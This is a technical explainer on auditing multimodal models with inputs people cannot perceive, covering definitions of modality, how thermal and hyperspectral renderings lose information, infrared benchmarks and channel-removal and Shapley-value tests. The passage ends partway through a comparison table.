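# Auditing multimodal models whose inputs humans cannot perceive

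## What counts as a separate input, and which inputs people cannot perceive

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes in more than one kind of data. The best-known ones combine text with photographs or sound. Others work on heat images, satellite measurements in a dozen bands of wavelength, molecules or DNA. People often cannot sense these inputs, or cannot interpret them unaided, which makes the models hard to audit. An audit is a structured check of what a model takes in, what it uses and whether people can rely on its outputs. Reviewers do much everyday auditing by looking at the input. They can check a doubtful caption against the photograph, but looking at an infrared image or a stretch of DNA won't settle whether a temperature estimate or prediction based on it is right.

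Counting a model's input channels, the separate streams of data it receives, is simple, but researchers disagree about when two channels are different kinds of input, or modalities. This disagreement has practical effects because engineers who classify a channel as "images" tend to give it the software and tests they made for photographs.

### Three definitions, four pairs of inputs

In *What is Multimodality?*, Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021) found two definitions of multimodality in use, though many papers give none, and proposed a third.

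The human-centred definition of a modality is based on the senses, so sight, hearing, touch, smell and taste each count as one. Its usual wording comes from a 2019 survey by Baltrušaitis and colleagues, who defined a modality as the way in which something "happens or is experienced". Guo and colleagues gave the machine-centred definition the same year, calling a modality "a particular way or mechanism of encoding information". That definition suits engineers, who for years built different types of neural network for images and text, although the transformer, the design behind current language models, now processes both.

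Parcalabescu and colleagues think that defining modalities by the human senses or by encoding doesn't work. Machines read magnetised tape and the pits on a DVD, but no human sense corresponds to either. Defining modalities by the senses would also group text with pictures, since people see both, while almost everyone in the field treats them as two modalities. Defining them by encoding would make a network of nodes and the table that lists its connections two modalities, though they hold the same facts.

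Their own definition depends on the task. A task is multimodal if two of its inputs reach the learning system in different forms, after any pre-processing. It is also multimodal if the forms are the same but the units of information in one input cannot be matched one to one with those in the other without losing something the task needs. These units are something like the metre and the second, which measure different things however many of them one collects. Their examples of units are edges and textures for images, the direction of time for video, concepts for text and nodes for graphs. They allow some error in the matching, because compression and poor recording damage all real data.

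The table applies the three definitions to four pairs. Parcalabescu and colleagues do not explicitly classify PNG and JPEG by sense or infrared by encoding, so those two cells are inferences.

| Pair | By sense | By encoding | By task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and text | Different: people hear one and see the other | Different: a series of amplitudes against character codes | Different if the task needs intonation or hesitation; the same if a transcript made beforehand is enough |
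| Text and a picture of text | The same: people see both | Different: character codes against pixels | Different, unless software turns the picture into characters beforehand |
| PNG and JPEG files of one picture | The same | Different, taken literally | The same, unless the task needs the extra channel that PNG offers for transparency or depth |
| Visible and infrared images | No verdict, because people do not experience infrared | The same, if both arrive as grids of intensities | The same |

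On the task-relative answer, whether the writing in a picture counts as a separate input depends heavily on how the system is built. In a contest to detect hateful memes, the winning entries received each meme as an image and its words separately as a string of characters, which made the task multimodal. A model that could read the words from the pixels would have done the same task with one modality.

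Later experiments suggest that the encoding definition is partly right here. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same questions, presented as text and as pictures of that text. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.56% from text and 30.71% from pictures. It could read the pictures, because it scored 94.77% when it first transcribed them and then solved the problems from its own transcripts in a separate pass. The gap arose mainly because models given pictures skipped the working and wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter. Changing the font alone shifted accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about equally well on the arithmetic problems in both formats (95.83% and 96.51%), so the gap depends on the model as much as on the data.

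Even "image" may be too coarse a category to predict how a model will behave. *TokenSwap* (2026) reports that replacing words in a question with photographs of the things they name lowered models' scores by between 13.5 and about 20 percentage points, while replacing them with images of the written words lowered scores much less.

### The case for treating infrared as an ordinary image

The table's verdict on infrared images rests on two points. Infrared and visible images reach the computer in the same form, as a stack of grids with photon counts for different ranges of energy. Infrared images can also be mapped one-to-one into the visible range by adding or subtracting a fixed frequency, as night-vision equipment does. Parcalabescu and colleagues consider it a strength of their definition that it covers signals people cannot perceive.

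But the existence of a one-to-one mapping is a weak condition, because any two sets of equal size have one. For example, a grid of 256 by 256 eight-bit numbers can hold a photograph, an infrared exposure or the spectrogram of a voice, and the three sets of possible grids match entry for entry. To be useful, the mapping must preserve whatever the task needs, by the paper's own account, but the paper's infrared example doesn't specify a task.

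Actual converters are also messier than a fixed shift. *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision* (Fu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a semi-transparent eyeglass that turns infrared light into visible colours. Infrared light frees electric charges in a layer of tiny mercury telluride crystals. A small number of charges makes one light-emitting layer glow red, and a larger number makes a second layer glow cyan as well. Shorter wavelengths free more charges, but so does stronger light, so a reddish patch may mean a long wavelength or a faint source. Calculations in the paper, based on standard thresholds of colour vision, suggest that a wearer could notice a change of 0.11 milliwatts per square centimetre, compared with 23.71 if only the brightness varied. However, a wearer who notices that two patches differ may not know whether the difference comes from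 the wavelength or the strength of the infrared light.

A computer can relabel wavelengths exactly, but the relabelled picture can still be hard to interpret. The brightness in a daylight photograph comes mostly from reflected light, and viewers have had a lifetime of practice interpreting shade and gloss. A thermal camera records radiation that an object emits because it is warm, together with radiation from the surroundings that scatters off it. *Why are thermal images blurry* (2023) explains that the object's own radiation dominates when its emissivity, the efficiency with which a surface radiates, is close to one, which is why thermal cameras work as thermometers. In general, though, the reading is ambiguous. *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect* (2026) shows that different combinations of temperature, emissivity and texture can produce an identical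 spectrum. A bright patch may be hotter than its neighbour or just a better radiator, and shifting the frequencies does not show which.

The objection is much stronger for thermal infrared than for near infrared, the band just beyond red. Near-infrared images show mainly reflected light, so a shifted image behaves much like a photograph.

People can see a thermal picture that has been made visible and still misjudge the temperatures it records. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested human annotators alongside 25 vision-language models. The annotators told thermal pictures from colour photographs 97 to 98% of the time, and they were right 84% of the time when comparing the temperatures of two people's foreheads, noses or chests. When ranking one person's body parts by temperature, they were right 54% of the time, where guessing gives about 17%. Their estimates of the temperature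 at a marked spot were off by 2.73 °C on average. Part of that error must come from judging shades of colour, so the figures do not show how much is due to missing knowledge of thermal physics.

However, the same experiment found that a few rounds of additional training on thermal data reduced Qwen-VL 2.5's error at marked spots from 2.88 °C to 1.55 °C. The model had been trained mostly on colour photographs, so what it learned from them was at least a usable starting point. *RGB-Th-Bench* (2025), a set of more than 1,600 yes-or-no questions on paired colour and thermal images, supports the same conclusion. Most models performed poorly, and their skill with ordinary images limited how well they did.

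The verdict is hardest to reconcile with another sentence in the 2021 paper, which describes a new modality as one that contributes information that larger, though not infinite, amounts of the old data could not deliver. Thermal images meet that test, since more daylight photographs of a forehead will not show whether it is two degrees too warm. A defender could answer that infrared pictures are themselves image data, so adding them is like adding dogs to a collection of cats, but that assumes infrared counts as image data, which is the point at issue. The consistent reading is probably that the answer depends on the task. Daylight and thermal images are one modality when the outline of a pedestrian is enough, and two when someone needs a temperature.

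### What later authors did with the question

Nobody seems to have settled what counts as a separate input. Seweryn, Wróblewska and Łukasik (2025), in *Survey of Action Recognition, Spotting and Spatio-Temporal Localization in Soccer*, quote all three definitions and then cover work that fits either of the older two. They note that two numerical encodings of the same text are multimodal under the machine-centred definition but a single modality under the human-centred one.

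Other definitions treat the difference between modalities as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, define a modality as a way in which a natural phenomenon is perceived or expressed, and their examples come from microphones, cameras and force sensors instead of ears and eyes. Morency had also co-written the 2019 survey behind the human-centred definition. In the 2022 account, two shots from one camera hardly differ, two languages differ slightly, and language and vision differ a lot. Liang and colleagues compare modalities by their basic elements, the frequencies of those elements, their structure, the amount of information, the noise and the relevance to a task. By these criteria, visible and thermal images share their elements and much of their structure but differ in information,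 noise and relevance, which seems a fair description.

*High-Modality Multimodal Transformer* (2022) measures how different two modalities are by estimating how much of what a model learns from one transfers to the other. It uses the result to decide whether one network can serve both. The estimate depends on the model and the task.

Satellite imaging provides the nearest thing to a counter-argument on infrared. In *Mission Critical*, Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) accept that satellite data usually arrives as a grid with height, width and channels, like a photograph, but argue that it is a distinct modality. Their reasons are that objects range from under a metre to many kilometres, overhead views have no natural "up", and sensors record more channels than a colour camera, with finer gradations. They cite results in which pre-training on ordinary photographs helped networks with some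 satellite tasks, but on others left them performing much worse than networks that started from random values. Pre-training on satellite data instead improved performance by as much as 18%. This is a position paper, written to win the field more attention, and satellite images differ from photographs in many ways besides wavelength. It does show that two inputs can share a file layout and still differ enough to need separate treatment.

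People decide what counts as a separate input according to what their work needs. *MMOne* (2025), on three-dimensional scenes, separates thermal from colour images because a sheet of paper hides a cup of hot tea in a colour image but not in a thermal one. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of methods for explaining models, groups time series with tables because models represent them alike, but separates program code from language because their syntax and meaning differ. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark that grades what models deliver, counts a PDF full of diagrams only as a document. An auditor loses little by not settling which inputs count as separate, as long as the record for each channel states what physical quantity was measured and what happened to the data before the model received it.

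### Why a person cannot inspect an input

People cannot perceive some signals because they fall outside the range of a human sense. Human eyes respond to wavelengths from about 380 to 700 nanometres, so they cannot see infrared, just as human ears cannot hear ultrasound. Google's Gemini 3 Pro accepts thermal images as coloured pictures. In the ThermEval tests, its temperature estimates at marked spots were off by 1.86 °C on average, a smaller error than the human annotators made, so a reviewer could hardly have corrected them by eye.

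Devices can extend a sense a little. Scientific American's *New Contacts Let You See Infrared Light* describes contact lenses that let people pick up Morse code from an infrared lamp and tell where the signal came from. Pit vipers detect infrared with a separate organ, the pit organ, which uses heat-sensitive channels and not the eye's light-sensitive proteins, according to *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*. If modalities are defined by senses, infrared would be a separate modality for a viper but part of sight for someone wearing the lenses.

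Humans have no sense at all for other signals, such as the activity of molecules and chromatin accessibility. Chromatin accessibility describes how loosely a cell packs its DNA at each place, and therefore which stretches other molecules can reach. Parcalabescu and colleagues give the example of Minnoye and colleagues (2020), who used deep learning to predict gene regulation from chromatin accessibility and transcription, the copying of genes into RNA. Shifting frequencies could not make such signals perceptible, even in principle, so someone has to invent a way to draw the data, and readers have to learn it.

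A third kind of input has too many dimensions to view at once. A colour photograph holds three values at each pixel, while a hyperspectral image holds tens to hundreds, one for each narrow band of wavelength. A screen can show only a few of these bands together, so any picture of the data leaves information out. The system in *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect* separates hyperspectral thermal images into temperature, emissivity and texture, which makes night scenes look like daylight. Different combinations of these can produce the same spectrum, even when every band is measured, so the system has to assume that emissivity varies smoothly, and the sharp result depends partly on that assumption. This input also belongs under infrared, as the reasons people cannot perceive an input often overlap.

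Finally, an input may be fully visible and in a form that experts read every day, yet contain a cue too subtle for anyone to notice. For example, models can predict a patient's recorded race from X-rays in which radiologists see no sign of it. This is perhaps the most awkward case for an auditor, because nothing in the image indicates that the viewer is missing something.

### How a channel turns into numbers inside a model

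Models receive every channel as numbers, so they do not sense anything either. The encoder is the part that converts those numbers into a form the rest of the model can use.

To process text, software splits it into words or parts of words, called tokens, and looks up a vector for each one. The vector is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers whose values the model learned in training. A common scheme for pictures cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each square is a list of 768 numbers. The encoder multiplies that list by learned weights to get a vector of fixed length, then passes the vectors for all the squares through further layers, which adjust each vector based on the others. The open models that Sun and colleagues tested all work roughly this way. The encoder turns the picture into a sequence of visual tokens, and a language model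 processes these together with the words.

*Brainish* (Liang, 2022) defines the basic unit of a modality as the one that the user decides not to break down further, such as a word in a text or a cropped object in an image. A DNA sequence can be fed to a model one letter at a time or in short runs of letters, and a spectrum can be fed in one band at a time or in groups of bands.

The same scheme also covers inputs that nobody can see. Sentinel-2, a European satellite, records 13 bands, so a square of 16 by 16 pixels holds 3,328 numbers. At 12 bits, each number has 4,096 possible levels, compared with 256 in an ordinary colour image. The model may not receive all of this data. Rolf and colleagues point out that common software libraries with pretrained networks accept only three channels, and that engineers often drop the remaining bands, ten in Sentinel-2's case, to make the data fit.

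Similarly, most public datasets of heat images contain false-coloured pictures instead of temperatures. Shrivastava and colleagues followed that practice, so Gemini 3 Pro received much the same coloured picture that a human reviewer would have seen. The task-relative definition deliberately ignores everything before the direct input to the learning system, but an auditor needs to examine those earlier steps because a bad calibration or a careless choice of bands damages the data there.

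### The questions an audit has to answer

This raises four questions: is the input sound, does the model use it, what in the input does it use, and is the output right? Thermal images show how easily one question can have a good answer while another has a bad one.

The accuracy of a thermal picture depends on the camera's calibration, the emissivity its software assumes, and the scale that maps colours to temperatures. If any of these is wrong, a model can process the picture correctly and still give the wrong temperature.

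An accurate image is no use if the model ignores it. Shrivastava and colleagues found that two models, MiniCPM-V 2.6 and the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3, occasionally disregarded the image and reported a fixed value such as 37 °C, normal human body temperature, which they could have produced from text alone. That answer may look plausible for healthy volunteers, but it is wrong for a person with a fever, whom the image is meant to identify.

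Even a model that uses the picture may rely on the wrong part of it. Recolouring a thermal image doesn't change the temperatures it shows, but several models recognised thermal images less reliably in some palettes than in others. They did better with palettes that run evenly from dark to light. The researchers infer that these models were responding to simple colour statistics.

A correct output proves little about whether a model can tell thermal images from colour ones. BLIP-2, an older vision-language model, labelled nearly every image as thermal. It therefore scored 93% and 98% on recoloured pictures for which "thermal" was always the right answer, but only 43% and 53%, close to chance, on balanced sets of thermal and colour images.

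## Converting an imperceptible signal into a picture or a description

Before people can review an input they cannot perceive, someone has to render it as a picture, audible sound or text. Renderings leave out some of the signal, and some add details that the sensor never recorded. Some models receive the rendering itself, so a reviewer who opens the same file has the same data, but others receive the raw signal, so the reviewer and the model work from different data.

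### What the usual conversions keep and discard

Thermal imaging software starts with one number per pixel, usually a temperature. It chooses a range, say 20 to 40 °C, divides it into 256 steps and assigns each step a colour from a palette. Each step covers about 0.08 °C, so smaller differences disappear, and everything hotter than 40 °C gets the same colour. Many cameras choose a new range for every frame, so the same forehead can be yellow in one picture and orange in the next. Without a colour bar showing the range, a viewer can tell which spots are hotter but not their temperatures.

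If the picture includes a colour bar and the palette never repeats a colour, a program can recover the temperatures to within one step. A vision-language model has to read the bar first. Most of the recent models that Shrivastava and colleagues tested did this without error, but the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3 often misplaced the decimal point, reading 33.5 as 335, and MiniCPM-V 2.6 occasionally added 200 to the true value. Models can also get the order of the colours wrong. In one example from *RGB-Th-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted three different orderings of the same six colours from cold to hot.

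Shrivastava and colleagues found sensitivity to palettes mainly in older or smaller models. LLaVA-1.5 recognised 44% and 29% of the recoloured thermal pictures from two street datasets, while Qwen-VL 2.5 recognised at least 99% of the pictures from each.

When a sensor records more bands than a screen has colours, software can assign three of the bands to red, green and blue. Satellite pictures often show near infrared as red, red light as green and green light as blue, which makes healthy plants bright red because they reflect near infrared strongly. The picture omits the other bands. Software can also combine bands, for example by averaging them or by computing the weighted sums that vary most across the pixels. Every band then has some influence on the picture, but the viewer cannot tell which band caused a change in colour. A rare material that covers only a few pixels adds little to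 the overall variation, so these sums may give tiny weights to the bands that best distinguish it.

To draw ultrasound as a spectrogram, software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and calculates the strength of each frequency in each window. It then plots frequency against time, using brightness to show strength. The plot normally leaves out phase, the position of each wave within its cycle. A 10-millisecond window can separate frequencies about 100 hertz apart, but it blurs the timing of any shorter sound, including many bat calls. A shorter window shows timing more precisely but makes close frequencies harder to separate.

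Playing a recording ten times slower turns a 50-kilohertz call into an audible 5-kilohertz one. This keeps every recorded sample, but the listener hears a false pitch and duration. Sounds originally below about 200 hertz become too low to hear.

Chemists draw a molecule as lines for bonds and letters for atoms, leaving out most carbons and hydrogens because readers can infer them. A careful drawing shows practically all of the input if the model receives only a list of atoms and bonds, but if the model receives three-dimensional coordinates, the drawing omits the bond lengths, the angles and the way the molecule folds. Twisting a chain around a single bond changes many of the coordinates but not the drawing.

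A model-written text caption discards the most information. For example, "A person standing beside a warm car" gives no temperature, outline or position. The information it keeps depends on the vocabulary the captioning model learned, mostly from descriptions of photographs.

### How much a band image has to hide

Shifting a single infrared band into the visible range can preserve every value, but three display colours cannot represent more than three independent bands. A pixel with B bands is a list of numbers, x = (b1, b2, …, bB). Selecting, averaging or weighting the bands to make a false-colour picture multiplies x by a 3 × B matrix M, which gives the three display values y = Mx. Two spectra x and x′ get the same colour whenever M(x − x′) = 0.

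The rank of M, the number of its linearly independent rows, is at most three. The number of independent directions that M sends to zero is B minus the rank, so at least B − 3 dimensions are invisible. For a sensor with 200 bands, that is at least 197. If the picture is grey, the three rows of M are identical, so the rank is one and 199 dimensions are invisible.

Suppose a sensor records four bands, b1 to b4, and the three colour channels of the display show b1, b2 and (b3 + b4)/2. The spectra (0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1) both appear as (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), because the last two bands average 0.4 in each, so a reviewer sees the same colour for both. A model that computes b4 − b3 can distinguish them, because it gets 0.6 for the first and −0.6 for the second.

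Any continuous mapping from four or more dimensions to three, even a curved one, gives some different spectra the same colour. Storage is also a limit, because an ordinary colour pixel has about 16.8 million possible values, while 200 bands at 12 bits each have 2 to the power of 2,400.

Real spectra use very little of this space because neighbouring bands tend to rise and fall together. A few well-chosen combinations can therefore capture most of the variation in a scene, and the practical loss may be much smaller than 197 out of 200. But variation across the scene is a poor guide to what a model uses. A gas that absorbs light in two narrow bands may hardly affect the total variation, and a model trained to find that gas would depend on exactly those bands.

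For a model that adds up weighted bands, an auditor can calculate whether the picture shows what the model uses. The picture fully shows the model's score only if the model's weights are a linear combination of the rows of M. In the example, the weights (0, 0, −1, 1) are perpendicular to all three rows, so the picture shows none of the score. Displaying b4 − b3 as one of the colours would fix this, but someone would have to know that this difference matters.

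Making more pictures is of limited help, because showing 200 bands takes 67 three-colour pictures and nobody can remember 67 colours for the same spot. A graph of one pixel's spectrum shows all 200 values at once, but an image of 256 by 256 pixels would need 65,536 graphs.

### Whether the reviewer and the model have the same data

The dimensions hidden from a reviewer give a model an advantage only if the model receives them. A vision-language model that receives a thermal picture instead of temperatures loses the same information as the reviewer. This makes the model's reasoning easier to check, but it makes agreement between the two weak evidence that they are right. If the palette shows everything above 40 °C in the same color, both can conclude that two machine parts are equally hot when one is at 45 °C and the other at 90 °C.

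*Thermo-VL* (Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that falls between these cases. Its separate encoder for thermal images expects three channels, so it receives a single grey channel copied three times. The coloured heat maps in the paper are only for human readers. If the palette never repeats a colour, the heat maps and the grey images hold the same values, but a reader may notice a sharp change of hue where the model's input has only a small step in brightness.

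If a model takes all 200 bands of a hyperspectral image, a false-colour picture gives a reviewer much less information than the model receives. To see what the model received, a reviewer should save the numbers as they enter the encoder, after any resizing, cropping or rounding, and render the picture from those.

### What infrared benchmarks have measured

Researchers have tested vision-language models on infrared pictures, but the form of the infrared data varies between tests. *RGB-Th-Bench* pairs photographs with colour-mapped thermal pictures of the same scenes. The 29 scenes are mostly industrial or household settings where an inspector might look for leaks, poor insulation or overheating. Each pair has 56 questions, four for each of 14 skills, and half of the skills involve only the photograph.

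*IF-Bench* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) has 680 four-option questions about 499 pictures from 23 infrared datasets. A vision-language model drafted most of the questions, and people corrected or removed the faulty ones. The researchers tested more than 40 models, asking each question eight times with the options in different orders and in two languages. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Vision-1.6, answered 84.2% correctly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, later gave the same questions to 11 models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

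In *IRGPT*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on infrared pictures with text. They tested it on nine tasks, including naming objects, marking their positions and counting pedestrians. Thushara and colleagues wrote about 15,000 yes-or-no questions with help from GPT-5.1, after discarding about a fifth of its suggestions.

| Tested by | Infrared input | Task | Best score | Chance | People |
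|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RGB-Th-Bench* | Colour-mapped thermal picture with a photograph | Yes or no | 67.3% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 50% | None reported |
| Huang and colleagues | Infrared pictures from public datasets | Four options | 86.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) | 25% | None reported |
| Cao and colleagues | Infrared pictures from public datasets | Naming an object, four options | 86.3% (IRGPT, before training on the tasks) | 25% | None reported |
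| Thushara and colleagues | Thermal picture alone | Yes or no | 86.3% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 50% | None reported |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | False-coloured thermal picture | Comparing two people's temperatures | 74% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 50% | 84% |

The best model was 10 points behind humans at comparing two people's temperatures, but Gemini 3 Pro did better than humans at ranking one person's body parts by temperature (61% against 54%). Without human scores on the other tests, it is hard to say whether 86% is good.

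A model can also score high overall by answering questions that don't require it to read heat. The 11 models that Huang and colleagues tested averaged 92.4% accuracy at identifying the type of scene, which a model can often recognise from outlines, but only 61.6% on questions about thermal features, such as which area is warmer. GPT-5.5 scored 82.8% overall, below the best result from 2025, although the two studies used different procedures.

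The stricter score in *RGB-Th-Bench* counts a skill as passed only when a model answers all four questions about it correctly. On pairs of photographs and thermal pictures, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, passed 17.24% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. It ranked in the lower half on photographs alone, so skill with photographs doesn't predict which model will do best with thermal pictures. The photograph-only and paired halves of the benchmark also use different questions, so the gap between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of adding a thermal picture.

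Training on the tasks made a much larger difference in Cao and colleagues' experiments. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at naming objects rose from 23.11%, about the level of guessing, to 96.32%, and their own model reached 99.79%. The pictures evidently held enough information for the task, and the models that hadn't been trained on it lacked practice with the pictures or with the form of the answers. None of the nine tasks required a model to give a temperature.

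Scores on the same benchmark can also come from different renderings. Thushara and colleagues report 69.15% for Thermo-VL on the picture pairs of *RGB-Th-Bench*, ahead of 67.26% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Thermo-VL received grey thermal images, while the Qwen figure matches the one originally published for coloured images. Some of the questions are about the colours of the palette, so the two models were probably not given equivalent tests. Thermo-VL adds a thermal encoder to Molmo, and the comparison between those two models is more informative. On the researchers' own questions, the encoder raised accuracy from 75.79% to 88.96% with both pictures, but only from 81.20% to 82.23% with the thermal picture alone.

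### Generated pictures and captions that add detail

An image-editing model can make an infrared picture look like a daylight photograph. A thermal camera does not record the colour of a coat or the paint on a car, so the model fills in colours that fit its training data. Thushara and colleagues warn that such translations may add false visible-light detail and suppress information about heat. The result can be easier to read than the original but less reliable as a record.

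Zhang and colleagues used these translations to help models, in a method they call generative visual prompting. They trained an editing model on 50,000 pairs of visible and thermal pictures, then gave the vision-language model both the infrared original and the generated photograph, with a short text about how infrared images work. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 71.1% to 74.2%.

The generated photograph alone lowered the average to 69.2%. Accuracy rose from 42.7% to 46.1% on counting objects and from 74.0% to 80.8% on recognising actions, but it fell from 58.9% to 50.0% on thermal features. The photograph seems to have made shapes clearer but lost some of the thermal information.

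Keeping the original infrared picture didn't fully prevent the damage. With both pictures but no explanatory text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.0% on thermal features, below its 58.9% with the infrared picture alone. The complete method also lowered this score for three smaller models, in one case from 58.4% to 49.8%, even though their average scores rose. It raised the thermal score of Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model tested with the method, from 71.6% to 74.1%. Larger models may be better at using the photograph for shapes and the infrared picture for heat.

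Huang and colleagues examined both answers and explanations when they replaced the infrared picture with a generated photograph. Average accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 70.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each lost more than 5 points while several small models improved. The score for how well the explanations cited heat, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 1.44 to 0.75. Some of that drop is expected, since a model that receives no infrared picture has no heat to cite. More worryingly, the models kept answering and expressed hardly any more uncertainty.

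Even when the infrared picture was available, an average of 36.9% of correct answers came with explanations that failed the researchers' standard. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the explanations, although both were also among the models tested. On 48 explanations, their combined verdicts agreed closely with human judgements. They scored only the text, and an explanation that cites heat properly may still not describe how the model reached its answer.

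Huang and colleagues' proposed remedy shows how wide that gap can be. Their system criticises an explanation, then rewrites it to refer to heat without changing the answer. The rewriting step works from the earlier text and the criticism, without using the image again. In tests on four small models, the share of correct answers with acceptable explanations rose from 87.5% to 93.9%. In one example, the revised text correctly describes the nose as darker than the forehead and cheeks. Auditors have reason for caution because the system can make an explanation more convincing without any new evidence about the picture or the model.

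Captions can also introduce outside detail during training. Cao and colleagues avoided generated infrared pictures because they considered them inauthentic, but they based many of their captions on visible-light photographs. For 84,284 pairs of infrared and visible-light pictures, a language model described the visible-light one, and that description became the draft of the infrared caption. Software first brightened photographs that were too dark. The researchers say people adapted these drafts, but a description of a photograph may mention the colour of a jacket or the writing on a sign, and may well omit heat. A model trained on such captions could learn to report details that its input doesn't contain.

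Developers then train other models on these captions. The model in *Beyond Omni* (2026) was trained on part of the same collection, including its paired captions, and then tested on IF-Bench. Thushara and colleagues instead added thermal pictures generated from ordinary photographs to their training data. Nobody measured the temperatures in those pictures, although the team's test questions use only real pairs.

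### Testing a rendering with a known change

An auditor can find out what information a rendering preserves by changing the raw signal by a known amount, rendering it again and comparing the two versions. The test has to include combinations of bands, especially those that matter to the task, because changing one band at a time can fail to reveal that information is lost. In the four-band example, raising either b3 or b4 alone by 0.1 raises the third display colour by 0.05, so both changes show up in the picture. But raising b3 by 0.1 and lowering b4 by 0.1 leaves the colour unchanged, even though b4 − b3 falls by 0.2.

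If the thermal palette spans 20 to 40 °C, warming a patch by 1 °C should move it about 13 steps along the palette. If the camera resets its range and the patch becomes the hottest thing in view, the rest of the picture will change colour too, though nothing else has warmed. The auditor should also show people both versions, because a change of one or two steps is present in the file but usually too small to notice.

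The same approach works for generated photographs. An auditor might raise the temperature of a face by 2 °C in the infrared data and translate the data again. If the photograph stays the same, it cannot be used to detect a fever. The auditor can also leave the infrared data unchanged and run the generator several times from different random starting points. If a coat is blue in one version and brown in the next, its colour did not come from the sensor, though even a coat that is always blue may reflect a bias in the generator. To test a caption, the auditor can swap the temperatures of two people and check whether the new caption names the other person as warmer.

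The model under audit should receive the altered signal as well. If its answer changes but the rendering does not, the reviewer is missing something that affects the model. If the rendering clearly shows the change but the model's answer stays the same, the auditor has to find out whether the model uses that part of the signal at all. The change needs to be larger than the sensor's noise. It also needs to stay within what the sensor could plausibly record, because otherwise the model may react only to how strange the input is.

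## Measuring how much a model relies on each input channel

An auditor who cannot read a signal can still find out whether a model depends on it by removing or replacing that input channel and comparing the model's answers before and after. Most published tests of this kind use text, sound and video, which people can perceive, but a few use thermal images or molecular structures.

### Removing a channel

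The simplest test compares the model's output with and without a channel. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, writes the effect of channel m on one input as

Δfₘ = |f(x) − f(x₋ₘ)|

Here f(x) is the model's output for the full input, and x₋ₘ is the same input with channel m replaced by a neutral reference, such as a blank image or an empty text. To measure reliance on channel m across a whole test set, an auditor can compare the model's accuracy on the full inputs with its accuracy on the altered ones.

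Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance*, ran this test on pedestrian detectors that use paired visible and thermal images. They blanked an image by reducing its contrast to zero, then measured the miss rate, averaged over several permitted levels of false alarms. CPFM, an earlier detector by some of the same researchers, had a miss rate of 6.62% with both images, 17.8% with only the thermal one and 46.7% with only the visible one. At night, losing the thermal image raised the miss rate from 5.61% to 80.9%. Even by day, losing the thermal image raised it more (from 7.09% to 30.72%) than losing the visible one did (to 20.52%).

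The test can also reveal a channel that a model ignores. Tian and colleagues adapted SSD, a detector for ordinary photographs, to take both a visible and a thermal picture. Its miss rate was 48.42% with or without the visible picture, and the separate day and night figures didn't change either. Without the thermal picture, the miss rate was 100%. Unless the published table contains a copying error, this detector didn't use the visible picture. After they retrained it with some degraded pictures, its miss rate fell to 31.39%, and removing the visible picture raised that to 34.73%.

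Removal also works for more abstract inputs. *MolWorld* (2026) describes a model that receives a network linking related molecules. The researchers removed or shuffled the links while keeping the model's weights and the prediction targets fixed, and concluded from the results that the encoder uses the links.

### Overlapping channels and Shapley values

Removing a channel to measure how much a model relies on it can badly understate that reliance when another channel carries some of the same information. Suppose a model sorts scenes into two equally common classes using a visible-light picture and an infrared one. Its accuracy is 50% with neither picture, 80% with visible light alone, 78% with infrared alone and 90% with both.

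Together, the infrared and visible channels raise accuracy by 40 points, and infrared alone raises it by 28. Removing infrared lowers accuracy by only 10 points, because the visible picture already supplies much of the same information, and removing visible light lowers it by 12. An auditor who ran only this removal test would conclude that infrared matters little and that the two channels contribute 22 points between them. If the auditor therefore skipped the calibration check on the infrared camera, a fault in it could go undetected and cause errors at night, when the visible picture may be useless and the model depends on infrared for nearly everything.

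The interaction between the channels measures how much they overlap. It equals the accuracy with both, minus the accuracy with each alone, plus the accuracy with neither: 90 − 80 − 78 + 50 = −18. A negative interaction means the channels overlap, and a positive one means they raise accuracy together by more than the sum of their separate gains.

Shapley values divide the total gain among the channels. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of cooperating players wins. The value of channel i is its added accuracy, averaged over all the orders in which someone could add the channels:

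φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of channels that excludes i. The number of channels is n, |S| is the number of channels in S, and v(S) is the accuracy with only the channels in S present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the channels in which exactly those in S come before i.

Two channels can be added in only two orders. Visible light adds 30 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 21. Infrared adds 28 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 19. The two values add up to the full 40-point gain.

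However, Shapley values do not show how the channels combine. The table compares the example with two extreme cases that have nearly the same Shapley values.

| Accuracy with neither / visible / infrared / both | Cost of removing infrared | Gain from infrared alone | Shapley values, visible and infrared | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 80 / 78 / 90 (partial overlap) | 10 | 28 | 21 and 19 | −18 |
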